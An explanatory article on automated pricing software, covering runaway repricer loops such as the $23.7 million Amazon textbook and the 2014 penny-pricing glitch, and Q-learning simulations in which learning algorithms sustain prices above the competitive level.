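# Interacting pricing algorithms, runaway prices and tacit collusion

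## How pricing software works and what economists mean by collusion

A pricing algorithm is any software that sets a seller's prices automatically, whether it follows a fixed rule or learns from results. Airlines and hotels have used pricing algorithms for decades, and online marketplaces have since made them available to traders with a few dozen listings.

Economists and competition authorities became interested in these programs because the programs usually respond to rival sellers' prices, which other programs often set. Simple rules can drive prices up by reacting to each other, as when two sellers' software raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in 2011. In computer simulations, learning algorithms have settled on prices well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Economists disagree about whether those high prices count as collusion,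 and following the disagreement requires a few definitions and a small worked example of a market.

### Fixed rules and learning algorithms

*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 pricing products that 130 firms sell to online traders. Many follow fixed rules chosen by the trader, such as matching the cheapest rival, staying 1% below it, tracking the median of a comparison group, or adding a set margin to cost. Traders can also combine conditions. One product lets them price €5 above the cheapest competitor so long as the price also stays €5 above cost. Another offers a rule that undercuts rivals until the price reaches a floor, then raises it back up in a single jump. Software that reacts to rivals' listed prices in this way is called a repricer. It needs no estimate of customer demand, and the same inputs always produce the same price.

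A learning algorithm starts with a goal, usually profit, though some products offer revenue or stock turnover instead. The program posts a price, observes what that price earned, revises its estimate of how good the price is, and chooses again. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) stresses that a seller sees only the profit from the price it charged and learns nothing directly about other prices. The program therefore has to explore by sometimes trying prices that don't look best, and it loses money when they turn out badly. According to an OECD (2025) note for the G7, more elaborate systems forecast demand and consider rivals' likely responses before changing a price.

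Some learning programs remember recent prices, their own and their rivals', and can learn to charge different prices in different situations. Others remember none and look for one price that does well on average. The difference matters because a program that can't remember a rival's price cut can't retaliate against it. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in most of the simulations, comes in both forms. Its designers intended it for a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. When the rival is also learning, the profit from any given price changes with the rival's behaviour, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that no general theorem guarantees that two such programs will settle into stable behaviour.

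Most of the software traders can buy is simpler than this. Calzolari and Hanspach found that only 27% of the products in their survey are marketed as self-learning, and they could not check those claims against the code. Cost may be part of the reason. For a hypothetical large shop with 15,000 items, products advertised as using AI or self-learning average about €1,970 a month, against about €340 for the rest. The survey leaves out software that firms write for themselves, so the largest retailers may well use something different. Still, most off-the-shelf products appear to run on rules, unlike the learning algorithms studied in the best-known simulations.

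### How common automated pricing is

Nobody has a reliable count, since firms guard their pricing methods. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports the newest figure, from a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 UK firms. In the three months to January 2026, 21% of firms said they used algorithms to adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year. The 21% includes users of repricers, but also firms such as a hotel that raises its rates as rooms fill up, even if it ignores competitors' prices, so the share using repricers is unknown.

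In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) resorted to job advertisements to study the United States. The share of pricing job postings that also called for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to adopt AI pricing.

The figure repeated most often in the literature is older and comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* by Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), who recorded sellers' prices on 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over two periods in 2014 and 2015. They couldn't see anyone's software, so they looked for sellers who had changed price at least 20 times and whose prices moved in step with a target (the lowest rival price, the second lowest, or Amazon's own). They found 543 probable algorithmic sellers. These were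 only 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but they were active on 513 of the products, or 31%.

Calvano and colleagues cite the Amazon data as showing that more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing, but the figure of roughly a third refers to best-selling products. The method would miss any algorithm that doesn't track one of the three targets, so it probably undercounts the sellers who use algorithms. On Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, more than half of sellers may now price by algorithm, according to later work that Calzolari and Hanspach cite.

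One seller in the Amazon data used software that always matched the lowest price among its rivals. The seller was evidently willing to sell for $12, yet most of the time it charged up to 40% more because its rivals did. A matching rule follows the lowest rival price up as readily as down, so it is less competitive than it sounds.

### A market with two sellers

To say that a price is too high, one needs a benchmark. Calvano and colleagues supplied the market that serves as one here, a duopoly (a market with two sellers) in which each seller offers one product that costs 1 per unit to supply. The products are similar without being identical. Each shopper buys from seller A, buys from seller B, or goes without. Under what economists call logit demand, the share of shoppers who buy from A is

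share of A = e^(4(2 − pA)) / (e^(4(2 − pA)) + e^(4(2 − pB)) + 1)

where pA and pB are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, 4 measures how sharply shoppers react to price, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A's profit per shopper is its margin, pA − 1, times its share. A lower price draws customers away from B, but never all of them, since some shoppers simply prefer B's product.

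The competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium, is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the simulations, gives this price as 1.473, at which each seller earns 0.223. The price is 47% above cost because shoppers have preferences between the products, which gives each seller some room to charge more. In the simplest textbook model, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer, competition pushes the price down to cost.

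The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' joint profit. Here it is 1.925, and each seller earns 0.338, or 51% more than under competition. Shoppers who still buy pay more, and the proportion who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%. Any price above the competitive price of 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
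| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| A undercuts B for one round | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Studies of pricing algorithms usually report their results as a profit gain, written Δ, which places the sellers' profit on a scale from competition (0) to monopoly (1):

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

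The gap between monopoly and competitive profit is about 0.115. If Δ = 0.85, each seller earns the competitive profit plus 85% of that gap (0.097). The total is about 0.320, some 44% above the competitive profit.

The scale measures profit, which doesn't rise in proportion to price. Profit is almost flat near the monopoly price, so sellers can earn most of the extra profit while charging less than that. In this market, both sellers reach Δ = 0.85 by charging about 1.77, which is 20% above the competitive price but only about 65% of the way from there to the monopoly price. Reading 0.85 as "85% of the way to monopoly prices" therefore overstates what shoppers pay.

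### Why high prices unravel, and how they can last

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and the market will open only once. By cutting its price to about 1.66, A can increase its share of shoppers from 36% to 62% and its profit from 0.338 to 0.412. B, still charging 1.925, would then earn less than it would under open competition. But B can reason the same way. Its best response to 1.66 is about 1.55, A's best response to that is about 1.51, and the responses converge on 1.473, where neither seller can gain by changing its price. At any shared price above 1.473, each seller would earn more by slightly undercutting the other, so a shared high price isn't stable in a single round.

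When sellers compete repeatedly, a price cut today also affects a seller's future profit, because its rival can respond. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0, only this period's profit matters. Calvano and colleagues use 0.95 in their main simulations.

Now let each seller follow a simple plan, which game theorists call grim trigger: charge 1.925 for as long as the other does, and after any undercutting charge 1.473 for ever. A seller that sticks to the plan earns 0.338 every period, worth 0.338 / (1 − δ) in total. A seller that cheats earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every period after that, worth 0.412 + 0.223 × δ / (1 − δ). Sticking to the plan pays better when

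δ > (0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

At δ = 0.95 the comparison isn't close. Sticking to the plan is worth about 6.75 and cheating about 4.65.

The punishment needn't last forever, either. With δ at 0.95, a single period back at the competitive price costs the cheat about 0.109 in discounted profit, more than the 0.074 gained by cheating, so a short punishment can also keep prices up. A strategy that keeps prices high while rivals do, and cuts them for a time after a rival undercuts, is called a reward-punishment scheme.

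Such a scheme works only if sellers can see each other's prices and care enough about later rounds. Online marketplaces meet both conditions well. Chen and colleagues describe how Amazon sends sellers near real-time updates on the lowest prices for a product. Many repricers advertise instant responses, although Amazon limits how often a price can change. If a rival's software can answer a price cut within the hour, the cut has little time to win extra sales. When rounds are that short, next round's profit is worth almost as much as this round's, which puts δ close to 1.

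None of this shows that high prices *will* emerge. Under the folk theorem, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game when players are patient enough, and charging 1.473 in every round is one of them. The theory doesn't explain how two sellers who never speak would settle on the same scheme. Some economists think this gap undermines the worry about algorithms. Kühn and Tadelis, whose 2018 paper den Boer and colleagues cite, argued that coordinating on a price is hard and that algorithms don't remove the difficulty.

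### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and prices that are merely high

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree to keep prices high. They may use software to carry out the agreement. A UK investigation found that online poster retailers had used simple pricing algorithms to run a cartel on Amazon, and the offence in that case was the agreement between people. In tacit collusion, sellers don't communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects rivals to punish a cut, as in the worked example. Competition law mostly covers only explicit agreements, so regulators have reason to worry about software that might learn to collude tacitly without being told to.

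A price can also be supracompetitive without any threat of punishment. Two learning algorithms might both settle at 1.77 because each has learned that a price cut brings retaliation, or because neither has tried a lower price often enough, against the rival's current behaviour, to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Shoppers pay 1.77 in both cases, but the second arrangement lasts only until one seller installs a better algorithm. Calvano and colleagues insist on the distinction for this reason, since firms would probably soon drop software that misses easy profits. That seems right if firms can tell that their software is performing badly, but a seller that sees high rival prices and healthy profits may have no reason to suspect it.

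Researchers disagree partly about what "collusion" means. Bichler and colleagues apply "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without being programmed to reach it. Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. Two researchers can therefore agree on every price in a simulation and disagree on whether it contains any collusion. Den Boer and colleagues find supracompetitive prices when they run Q-learning, but deny that the algorithm systematically learns to collude. Average prices can't settle that argument, because it depends on whether a seller that cut its price would gain once its rival had responded. In a simulation, an experimenter can test this by forcing the cut and watching what the other program does.

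## The Amazon textbook that reached $23.7 million

Two programs set the textbook's price by following fixed rules, without any learning. In April 2011, a postdoctoral researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

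In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recalls that he first suspected a graduate student was playing a joke. But the two sellers looked like real businesses, with more than 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings over the previous year, so he kept checking the page.

### The prices Eisen recorded

A seller called profnath offered the cheaper new copy. Bordeebook, the other seller, asked $2,198,177.95, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price. A day later both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from about $468,000 to under $5,000. By that evening bordeebook had raised its price again, to $3,536,675.57, which restored the ratio of 1.270589.

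After a few more days Eisen had the whole pattern. Once a day profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. The two prices stayed close together for several hours, until bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Applying those two factors in turn to the first day's prices reproduces what he saw:

| Move | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1.730 million | $2.198 million |
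| profnath reprices | $2.194 million | $2.198 million |
| bordeebook reprices | $2.194 million | $2.788 million |
| profnath reprices | $2.783 million | $2.788 million |
| bordeebook reprices | $2.783 million | $3.537 million |
| Peak, 18 April | $18.652 million | $23.699 million |

profnath's rule was an undercutting rule, yet every move it made was a price rise of about 27%, because bordeebook had gone up in the meantime.

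Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 27% higher. Someone had evidently intervened, but only to correct the price. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book back up at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) gave its price as $976.98 on 25 April. Under the old pattern, with one round of price changes a day, the two copies would have cost about $275 and $349 on the 23rd, and $442 and $562 on the 25th. The timing or one of the rules had therefore probably changed, though the price was clearly climbing again.

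Neither the sellers nor Amazon answered CNN's questions, so the two rules are Eisen's inference from the prices alone. The inference is very safe because the same two ratios kept recurring to several decimal places. A single absurd price would be much weaker evidence. Fortune (2020) reports that some marketplace sellers deliberately set outrageous prices on out-of-stock goods because that is quicker than taking the listing down.

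### What each rule was probably for

profnath's rule is easy to explain. The seller presumably had a new copy and wanted it to be the cheapest on offer, but only just. Against a rival at $10.00, the rule gives $9.98.

bordeebook's rule is odder, since a seller who always charges 27% more than its only competitor would seem to be guaranteeing that it never makes a sale. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't own the book. On this account it had seen profnath's listing and put up one of its own, trusting that its much longer record of good ratings would attract some buyers anyway. If an order came in, it would have to buy a copy elsewhere and send it on, so its price had to cover that cost with something left over. This is a conjecture, and nobody from bordeebook ever confirmed it.

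Gregory (2011), a rare-book dealer, offers a different explanation in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*. He says some sellers who know little about a book overprice it on purpose, to suggest that their copy is better or that they are a better class of bookseller. His example is a copy priced at $55 against a rival's $50. Both explanations fit the prices, although a 27% premium is large for a signal and fairly natural for a reseller who has to buy the book first.

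On either reading, both rules rest on the assumption that the other seller's price reflects some judgement of what the book is worth. That is usually reasonable, but here each program apparently based its price only on the other's. The used copies at $35.54 had no effect on either price, and neither did the lack of buyers at $2 million.

The reset on 19 April resembles the forced price cut that experimenters use to test for collusion. profnath's price fell by more than 99.99% overnight. bordeebook's program set its price 27% above the new one, as it would have done after any other change, instead of undercutting it in retaliation. Nothing in this looks like a reward-punishment scheme, and at $23.7 million there was no profit for such a scheme to protect. Learning algorithms reach high prices in a different way, and they stop at prices people will still pay.

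### When two rules run away

Write a for the factor in one seller's rule and b for the factor in the other's. If each seller reprices once per round, a full round multiplies both prices by a × b, and after n rounds

price = starting price × (a × b)^n

For the fly book, a × b = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, so the price rose by 26.84% each round and doubled in just under three rounds. Over ten rounds it grew by a factor of about 10.78, from $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23.7 million. According to CNN, Eisen watched the page from 8 to 18 April, and a daily cycle should give ten rounds in those ten days.

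Nobody knows at what price the loop started. If it began near $135, the price to which bordeebook returned after the reset, it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, it would have started in late February. The price would have looked only slightly high to a casual visitor for the first week, then passed $1,000 in the ninth round and $1 million in the 38th.

Eisen noticed that prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two sellers' pricing factors is greater than 1. Undercutting prevents this only if it is deep enough to cancel the other seller's markup. Against bordeebook's markup of 27%, profnath would have needed to undercut by more than 21%, but it undercut by only 0.17%. Testing either program alone would have revealed no problem, because against a rival whose price stayed at $50, profnath would have settled at $49.92 and bordeebook at $63.53.

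When a × b is below 1, the same mechanism drives prices down. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the product is 0.9801, and their prices halve about every 35 rounds until they hit a floor, or a penny if there isn't one. This is the more common outcome in the used-book trade. Gregory describes most book prices as racing to the bottom, with the bulk sellers of penny books making their money on the shipping charge. If a × b is exactly 1, as when both sellers match each other's price, prices stay where they started.

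A fixed amount in one of the rules changes the picture. Dana Popescu, who studied these rules from a modelling point of view, describes one in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* that suits a seller with better ratings than its competitor: take the lowest price you would accept and add a percentage of the competitor's price. Call the fixed amount c. If one seller charges c + b × (the other's price) and the other charges a times the result, then as long as a × b is below 1 the first seller's price settles at

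c / (1 − a × b)

If bordeebook had charged $20 plus half of profnath's price, and profnath had kept its factor of 0.9983, bordeebook's price would have settled at $39.93, whether it started at $10 or at $2 million. The product of the two factors would have been about 0.499, so each round of repricing would have cut the gap to $39.93 by about half. Popescu found that sellers using simple rules like this, with sensibly estimated numbers, did as well as competitors with more elaborate methods.

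Still, the price at which such a pair settles depends on the numbers the sellers entered. Doubling the $20 doubles the final price, regardless of demand. If the product of the factors is 1, the fixed amount keeps being added and prices never settle. For example, one of the off-the-shelf rules described earlier keeps a seller €5 above its cheapest competitor. If its only competitor matched its price, both prices would rise by €5 every round. They would rise much more slowly than the fly book's prices did, but also without a natural limit.

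With three or more sellers, the outcome depends on which rivals each seller tracks. If each seller follows one other and the chain closes in a ring, the same condition applies, with all the factors multiplied together. Many repricers track the cheapest rival instead, and then one extra seller can be enough to stop an upward spiral. If a third seller of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly* had, like profnath, charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price, the two undercutters would have reacted to each other and drifted slowly down, while bordeebook stayed 27% above them without influencing either. A third seller who left a new copy at $50 would also have ended the spiral. The fly book was unusually exposed because exactly two new copies were for sale, each priced by a program. Popular products have many sellers, so their prices are less likely to spiral this way. Eisen guessed that larger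 groups could produce even stranger price patterns, which an outsider would find harder to work out.

### Goods for a penny

The best-known case of prices collapsing instead of rising came on Friday 12 December 2014. Between 7pm and 8pm, traders on Amazon's UK site who used the repricing software RepricerExpress found their stock on sale for as little as 1p. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* reports an estimate that up to 75 million items and around 2,000 sellers were affected, but the estimate comes from Feedvisor, a competing repricing firm.

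Unlike the fly book, these goods sold. Martin Le Corre, a toy seller interviewed in The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*, learned of the problem when a competitor phoned him, and he had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. Another trader sold one customer 59 mobile phones, worth £1,500, for a penny each. The video-game retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014) that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59.

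Amazon cancelled most of the orders, so the final losses were smaller than the first estimates. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses bore most of the losses because their orders shipped automatically, often before anyone could stop them. Le Corre thought the hour might cost him more than £100,000, and Amazon had already marked over £30,000 of his orders as dispatched. The owner of a fancy-dress business estimated her loss at £15,000 to £20,000. Go2Games's chief executive said in Manchester Digital's *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch* that the company could have lost more than £300,000 if it had kept more stock with Amazon.

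Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny, and Popescu likewise blames a rule that kept setting prices slightly below competitors'. That would make the incident a price spiral with a × b below 1. Channel 4 News reported that the software had put goods on sale at minimum prices, which suggests a single jump, but added that the cause was still unclear. The company's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, told EcommerceBytes only that a software problem had sent incorrect prices to Amazon (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*).

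The speed of the collapse counts against an undercutting loop. If two sellers undercut each other by 1% at a time, and never by less than a penny, a £20 item needs roughly 400 successive cuts to reach 1p, or one every nine seconds for an hour. RepricerExpress advertised a capacity of 60,000 listings an hour, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. Feedvisor's estimate implies about 37,500 items per seller, so even if each seller had that capacity to itself, the software could have repriced an average item only once or twice in the hour. Much bigger undercuts would lower prices faster, but sellers rarely choose them. A fault that overwrote prices all at once seems more likely, which would make the incident a poor example of interacting algorithms, although people often cite it as one. Whatever went wrong, the program was applying sellers'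 rules and did not learn from the market.

### What floors and ceilings stop

The usual protection against both kinds of failure is to set a minimum and a maximum price for each item. Victor Rosenman, Feedvisor's chief executive, told CNN that such limits would easily have prevented the fly-book spiral and called their absence "a very basic mistake". They have since become common. Calzolari and Hanspach list minimum and maximum prices among the standard inputs of rule-based repricers, and Amazon's free repricing tool for sellers includes them.

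A price limit doesn't change the factors, so prices still move in the same direction but stop sooner. A ceiling set by one seller is enough to stop both prices. If bordeebook had set a ceiling of $200 after the reset, its price would have gone from $134.97 to $171.20 and then to $200, and profnath's would have stopped at $199.66. If only profnath had set a $200 ceiling, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. Floors work the same way in a downward spiral, where a seller with no floor ends up just below the floor of the seller who has one.

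What the software does at a price limit also matters. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a simplified repricer for a laboratory market in which two sellers take turns to set whole-number prices from 2 to 10 and the cheaper one makes the sale. Users choose whether a price that would go out of range moves to the maximum, moves to the minimum or stays the same. When both sellers undercut by 1 and choose the minimum, both prices fall to 2 and stay there. If they choose the maximum instead, they undercut each other from 10 down to 2, jump back to 10 and start again, and the average sale price is about 5.1. With the same undercutting rule, a setting that most users would think of as a safety feature therefore more than doubles the average price.

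RepricerExpress was never supposed to go below the minimum price a seller had entered, as Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out, but on 12 December it somehow did. A limit inside a program is of little use when the program itself fails. A separate check by the marketplace is more reliable because it applies to every price, whatever software sent it. Amazon was already moving that way. The week before the incident, EcommerceBytes reports, it had told UK sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of its pricing-error rules for all their products at once. They would have to enter a minimum and maximum for each product, and where they didn't, Amazon would deactivate any listing whose price looked like a mistake.

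Limits like these catch absurd prices but do much less about prices that are merely too high, because a seller who wants flexibility will set the ceiling well above what it expects to charge. With a $200 ceiling, and used copies listed at $35.54, the two new copies of *The Making of a Fly* would have stayed at about $200 indefinitely, and no pricing-error rule would have flagged them.

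## The case that learning algorithms really do collude

Two learning programs can settle on a price that is high but still well below any ceiling a seller is likely to set. The view that such prices are real collusion rests mainly on the simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Much of the later work extends or disputes their result.

Computer scientists had been getting high prices from simulated learning programs since the late 1990s, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), an article for competition-policy readers. But in 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners held back output even when they had no memory of a rival's past moves and therefore couldn't punish anyone, which looked like bad learning. To show that Q-learners can also raise prices by learning well, Calvano and colleagues had to examine the strategies behind the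 prices.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation the seller might be in and a column for each price it might charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then, in every later situation, the price with the highest estimate. Unless it is exploring, the program charges the price with the highest estimate in the row for the current situation.

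Calvano and colleagues used the duopoly whose competitive price is 1.473 and whose monopoly price is 1.925. Each seller could charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The situation, or state, was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, a table of 3,375 cells. The programs started with no information about demand or costs, and they used the rival's price only as part of a row's label.

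After each period the program revises a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95, as before. The last term accounts for future profits, so a price that earns well today but leads to a bad state gets a lower estimate.

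Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they go on doing so, seller A earns 0.3223 every period, which is worth 0.3223 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 6.45 in total. But A's table currently gives a cut to 1.62 a slightly higher value, 6.50, so the program makes the cut and earns 0.354 that period. The new state is the pair (1.62, 1.78). Say the highest number in that row is 6.21, because B has usually answered such cuts with a low price of its own. With α = 0.15,

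new estimate = 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.21) ≈ 6.46

A second try with the same result lowers the estimate to 6.43, and holding the price at 1.78 now looks better. The 6.50 and the 6.21 are invented for the example, but the two profits follow from the demand formula. The program contains no explicit reference to retaliation. B's likely response affects A's choice only by lowering the numbers in the rows that follow a price cut.

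To make the program explore, Calvano and colleagues had it sometimes pick a price at random. The probability of a random pick after t periods is e^(−βt), where β sets how fast the probability falls. In the setting they studied most closely, β is 0.000004, so the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and under 2% after a million.

### When the rival is learning too

A theorem from 1992 covers a single Q-learner in an environment that doesn't change. If the program keeps trying every price in every state while its exploration gradually dies away, its table converges on the true values and it ends up with the best possible policy. The guarantee still holds against a rival that follows a fixed rule, such as a simple repricer, because the rule is part of the unchanging environment, provided the learner's states include whatever the rival reacts to.

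The guarantee fails when the rival is also learning. In the example, the value of 6.21 depended on how B tended to respond to a cut. If B's table has changed since then, that value and every estimate that draws on it are out of date. A's revisions change A's behaviour, which puts B's table out of date in turn. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, describes this as learning against a moving target. Even if two such programs settle, neither has necessarily found the best response to the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) still contrasts the well-understood case of one Q-learner with that of several, where much less is known.

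Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the programs first and checked afterwards whether they had settled, and on what.

### Ten million simulated markets

The values of α and β are somewhat arbitrary, so a result that held for only one pair would be weak evidence. Calvano and colleagues took 100 values of α, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 values of β, up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 sessions at each of the 10,000 combinations. Random exploration visits each cell only about four times per session at the highest β, compared with about 450 times at the lowest. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, which happened in nearly all sessions.

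The average profit gain Δ was between 70% and 90% across the whole grid. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

Near the middle of the grid, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Critics cite this slowness as a weakness of the result. But profits start to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learners built on neural networks reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs. Klein treats Q-learning as a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm's pricing software runs on Q-learning alone.

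Calvano and colleagues looked more closely at the setting with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where the average profit gain is 85%. If the algorithms are coordinating, they do it differently from session to session. In 64% of sessions each seller ended up charging a constant price, but the two sellers charged the same price in only 28% of all sessions. Prices alternated between two pairs in 24% of sessions and went through longer cycles, with lower profits, in the remaining 12%.

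### Why Calvano and colleagues call it collusion

Two controls can test whether the high prices come from a reward-punishment scheme. Such a scheme needs both memory and concern for the future, so if it causes the high prices, removing either should make them disappear.

The extra profits almost disappear when the programs have no memory or put little weight on future profits (a low δ). For programs without memory, Calvano and colleagues report a profit gain of 18.5%. About 12 points of that could come from the list of allowed prices, because the competitive price of 1.473 isn't on it and two sellers who round up to the next price, 1.51, already earn that much. For programs with memory, the profit gain falls steadily as δ falls. At δ = 0.35, just below the threshold of about 0.39 at which grim trigger stops working in this market, the gain is 16%. It then rises slightly as δ approaches zero,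 which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

Other economists later found memoryless Q-learners that did keep prices high, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the difference to how the programs explore. They simulated two sellers of identical products that cost 1 to supply. Memoryless programs that explored at random almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest allowed price above cost. Other memoryless programs never explored at random but started with inflated estimates for every price, so they tried one price after another as each earned less than estimated. These programs kept prices far above cost. The paper calls this spurious collusion, because the sellers were missing a chance to earn more. It reserves "genuine" for patient programs with memory and random exploration,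 which earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit in the same market.

The controls show that memory and patience matter, but not how the programs use them. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had already settled, forced one seller to make the price cut that would earn it the most in a single period, and then let both programs price as they had learned to.

In the sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, A's best one-period cut is to 1.62, which lifts its profit from 0.322 to 0.354. In the next period, B's program lowers its price by 13% on average, to about 1.54. A's own program, now setting A's price again, drops to about 1.56. At those prices A earns roughly 0.25, so in the first period of the price war alone it loses more than twice what it gained from the cut. Prices then climb back to 1.78 over several periods. Over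 the whole episode, A's discounted profit is about 3% lower than if it had never cut its price.

Calvano and colleagues repeated the exercise for every possible price cut. The price war usually ended after five to seven periods, and the cut lost money in more than 95% of cases (93.6% when sessions that ended in unequal or cycling prices are included). Across the grid of α and β, settings with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

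Responses to small price cuts are the strongest evidence of collusion. If A cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.74, B still drops to about 1.54 and A follows it down to 1.55, so both prices fall much further than the original cut before they recover. If prices were merely drifting back to their resting point, they should not first move further away from it. Calvano and colleagues think only punishment explains this pattern. The pattern rules out the simplest mechanical explanation, though perhaps not every one.

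Each program's strategy was also close to the most profitable response to its rival's. In about half the sessions at the chosen setting, neither seller could have earned more by switching to any other strategy, given its rival's final strategy. The average shortfall from the best response, over all sessions, was 0.2% of discounted profit, and the average did not exceed 1.2% at any point on the grid. A firm using either program would therefore have had little reason to replace it. The programs made more mistakes in states they rarely reached, so their threats were seldom the best response in every situation, a stricter standard that game theorists call subgame perfection.

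An independent test found the same pattern. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market. When one learner was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 of the pairs, by 0.30 on average. Prices returned to their earlier level in 98% of pairs, and the forced cut lost money in 92%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the pattern but deny that it deters deviation, because they calculate that a better-planned deviation would be profitable.

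### How well the result holds up in harder markets

Two identical sellers facing constant demand are about the easiest case for collusion. Calvano and colleagues changed the market in several ways that should make collusion harder, mostly one at a time, and repeated the forced price cut in each version.

| Market | Profit gain Δ | Sessions in which a forced cut loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% | 94% |
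| Three sellers | 64% | 88% |
| Four sellers | 56% | 90% |
| Products that shoppers regard as identical | 77% | 88% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% | 99% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% | 84% |
| A third seller that comes and goes at random | 57–58% | 43–45% |
| Programs that remember two periods | 57% | 44% |

Economic theory predicts that collusion gets harder with more sellers, and the profit gain does fall as sellers are added. Part of the fall may come from poorer learning. The table grows from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64% to 75%.

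Unequal costs weakened collusion less than economists would usually expect. They usually assume that unequal firms find it hard to collude, because the firms have to agree on how to split the gains as well as how high to push prices. With one seller's cost at 1 and the other's at 0.5, the profit gain was still 76%, and with the other's at 0.25 it was 71%. The higher-cost seller did better relative to its competitive profit than its rival did. To maximise joint profit, the lower-cost seller would have to take more of the market, but the other seller would lose from that and nobody can compensate it. The programs instead split the market more evenly, which reduced their joint profit.

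In some runs, demand also jumped at random between three levels, and the programs couldn't see the level before setting their prices. Moderate jumps reduced the profit gain to 80%, and larger ones to 70%.

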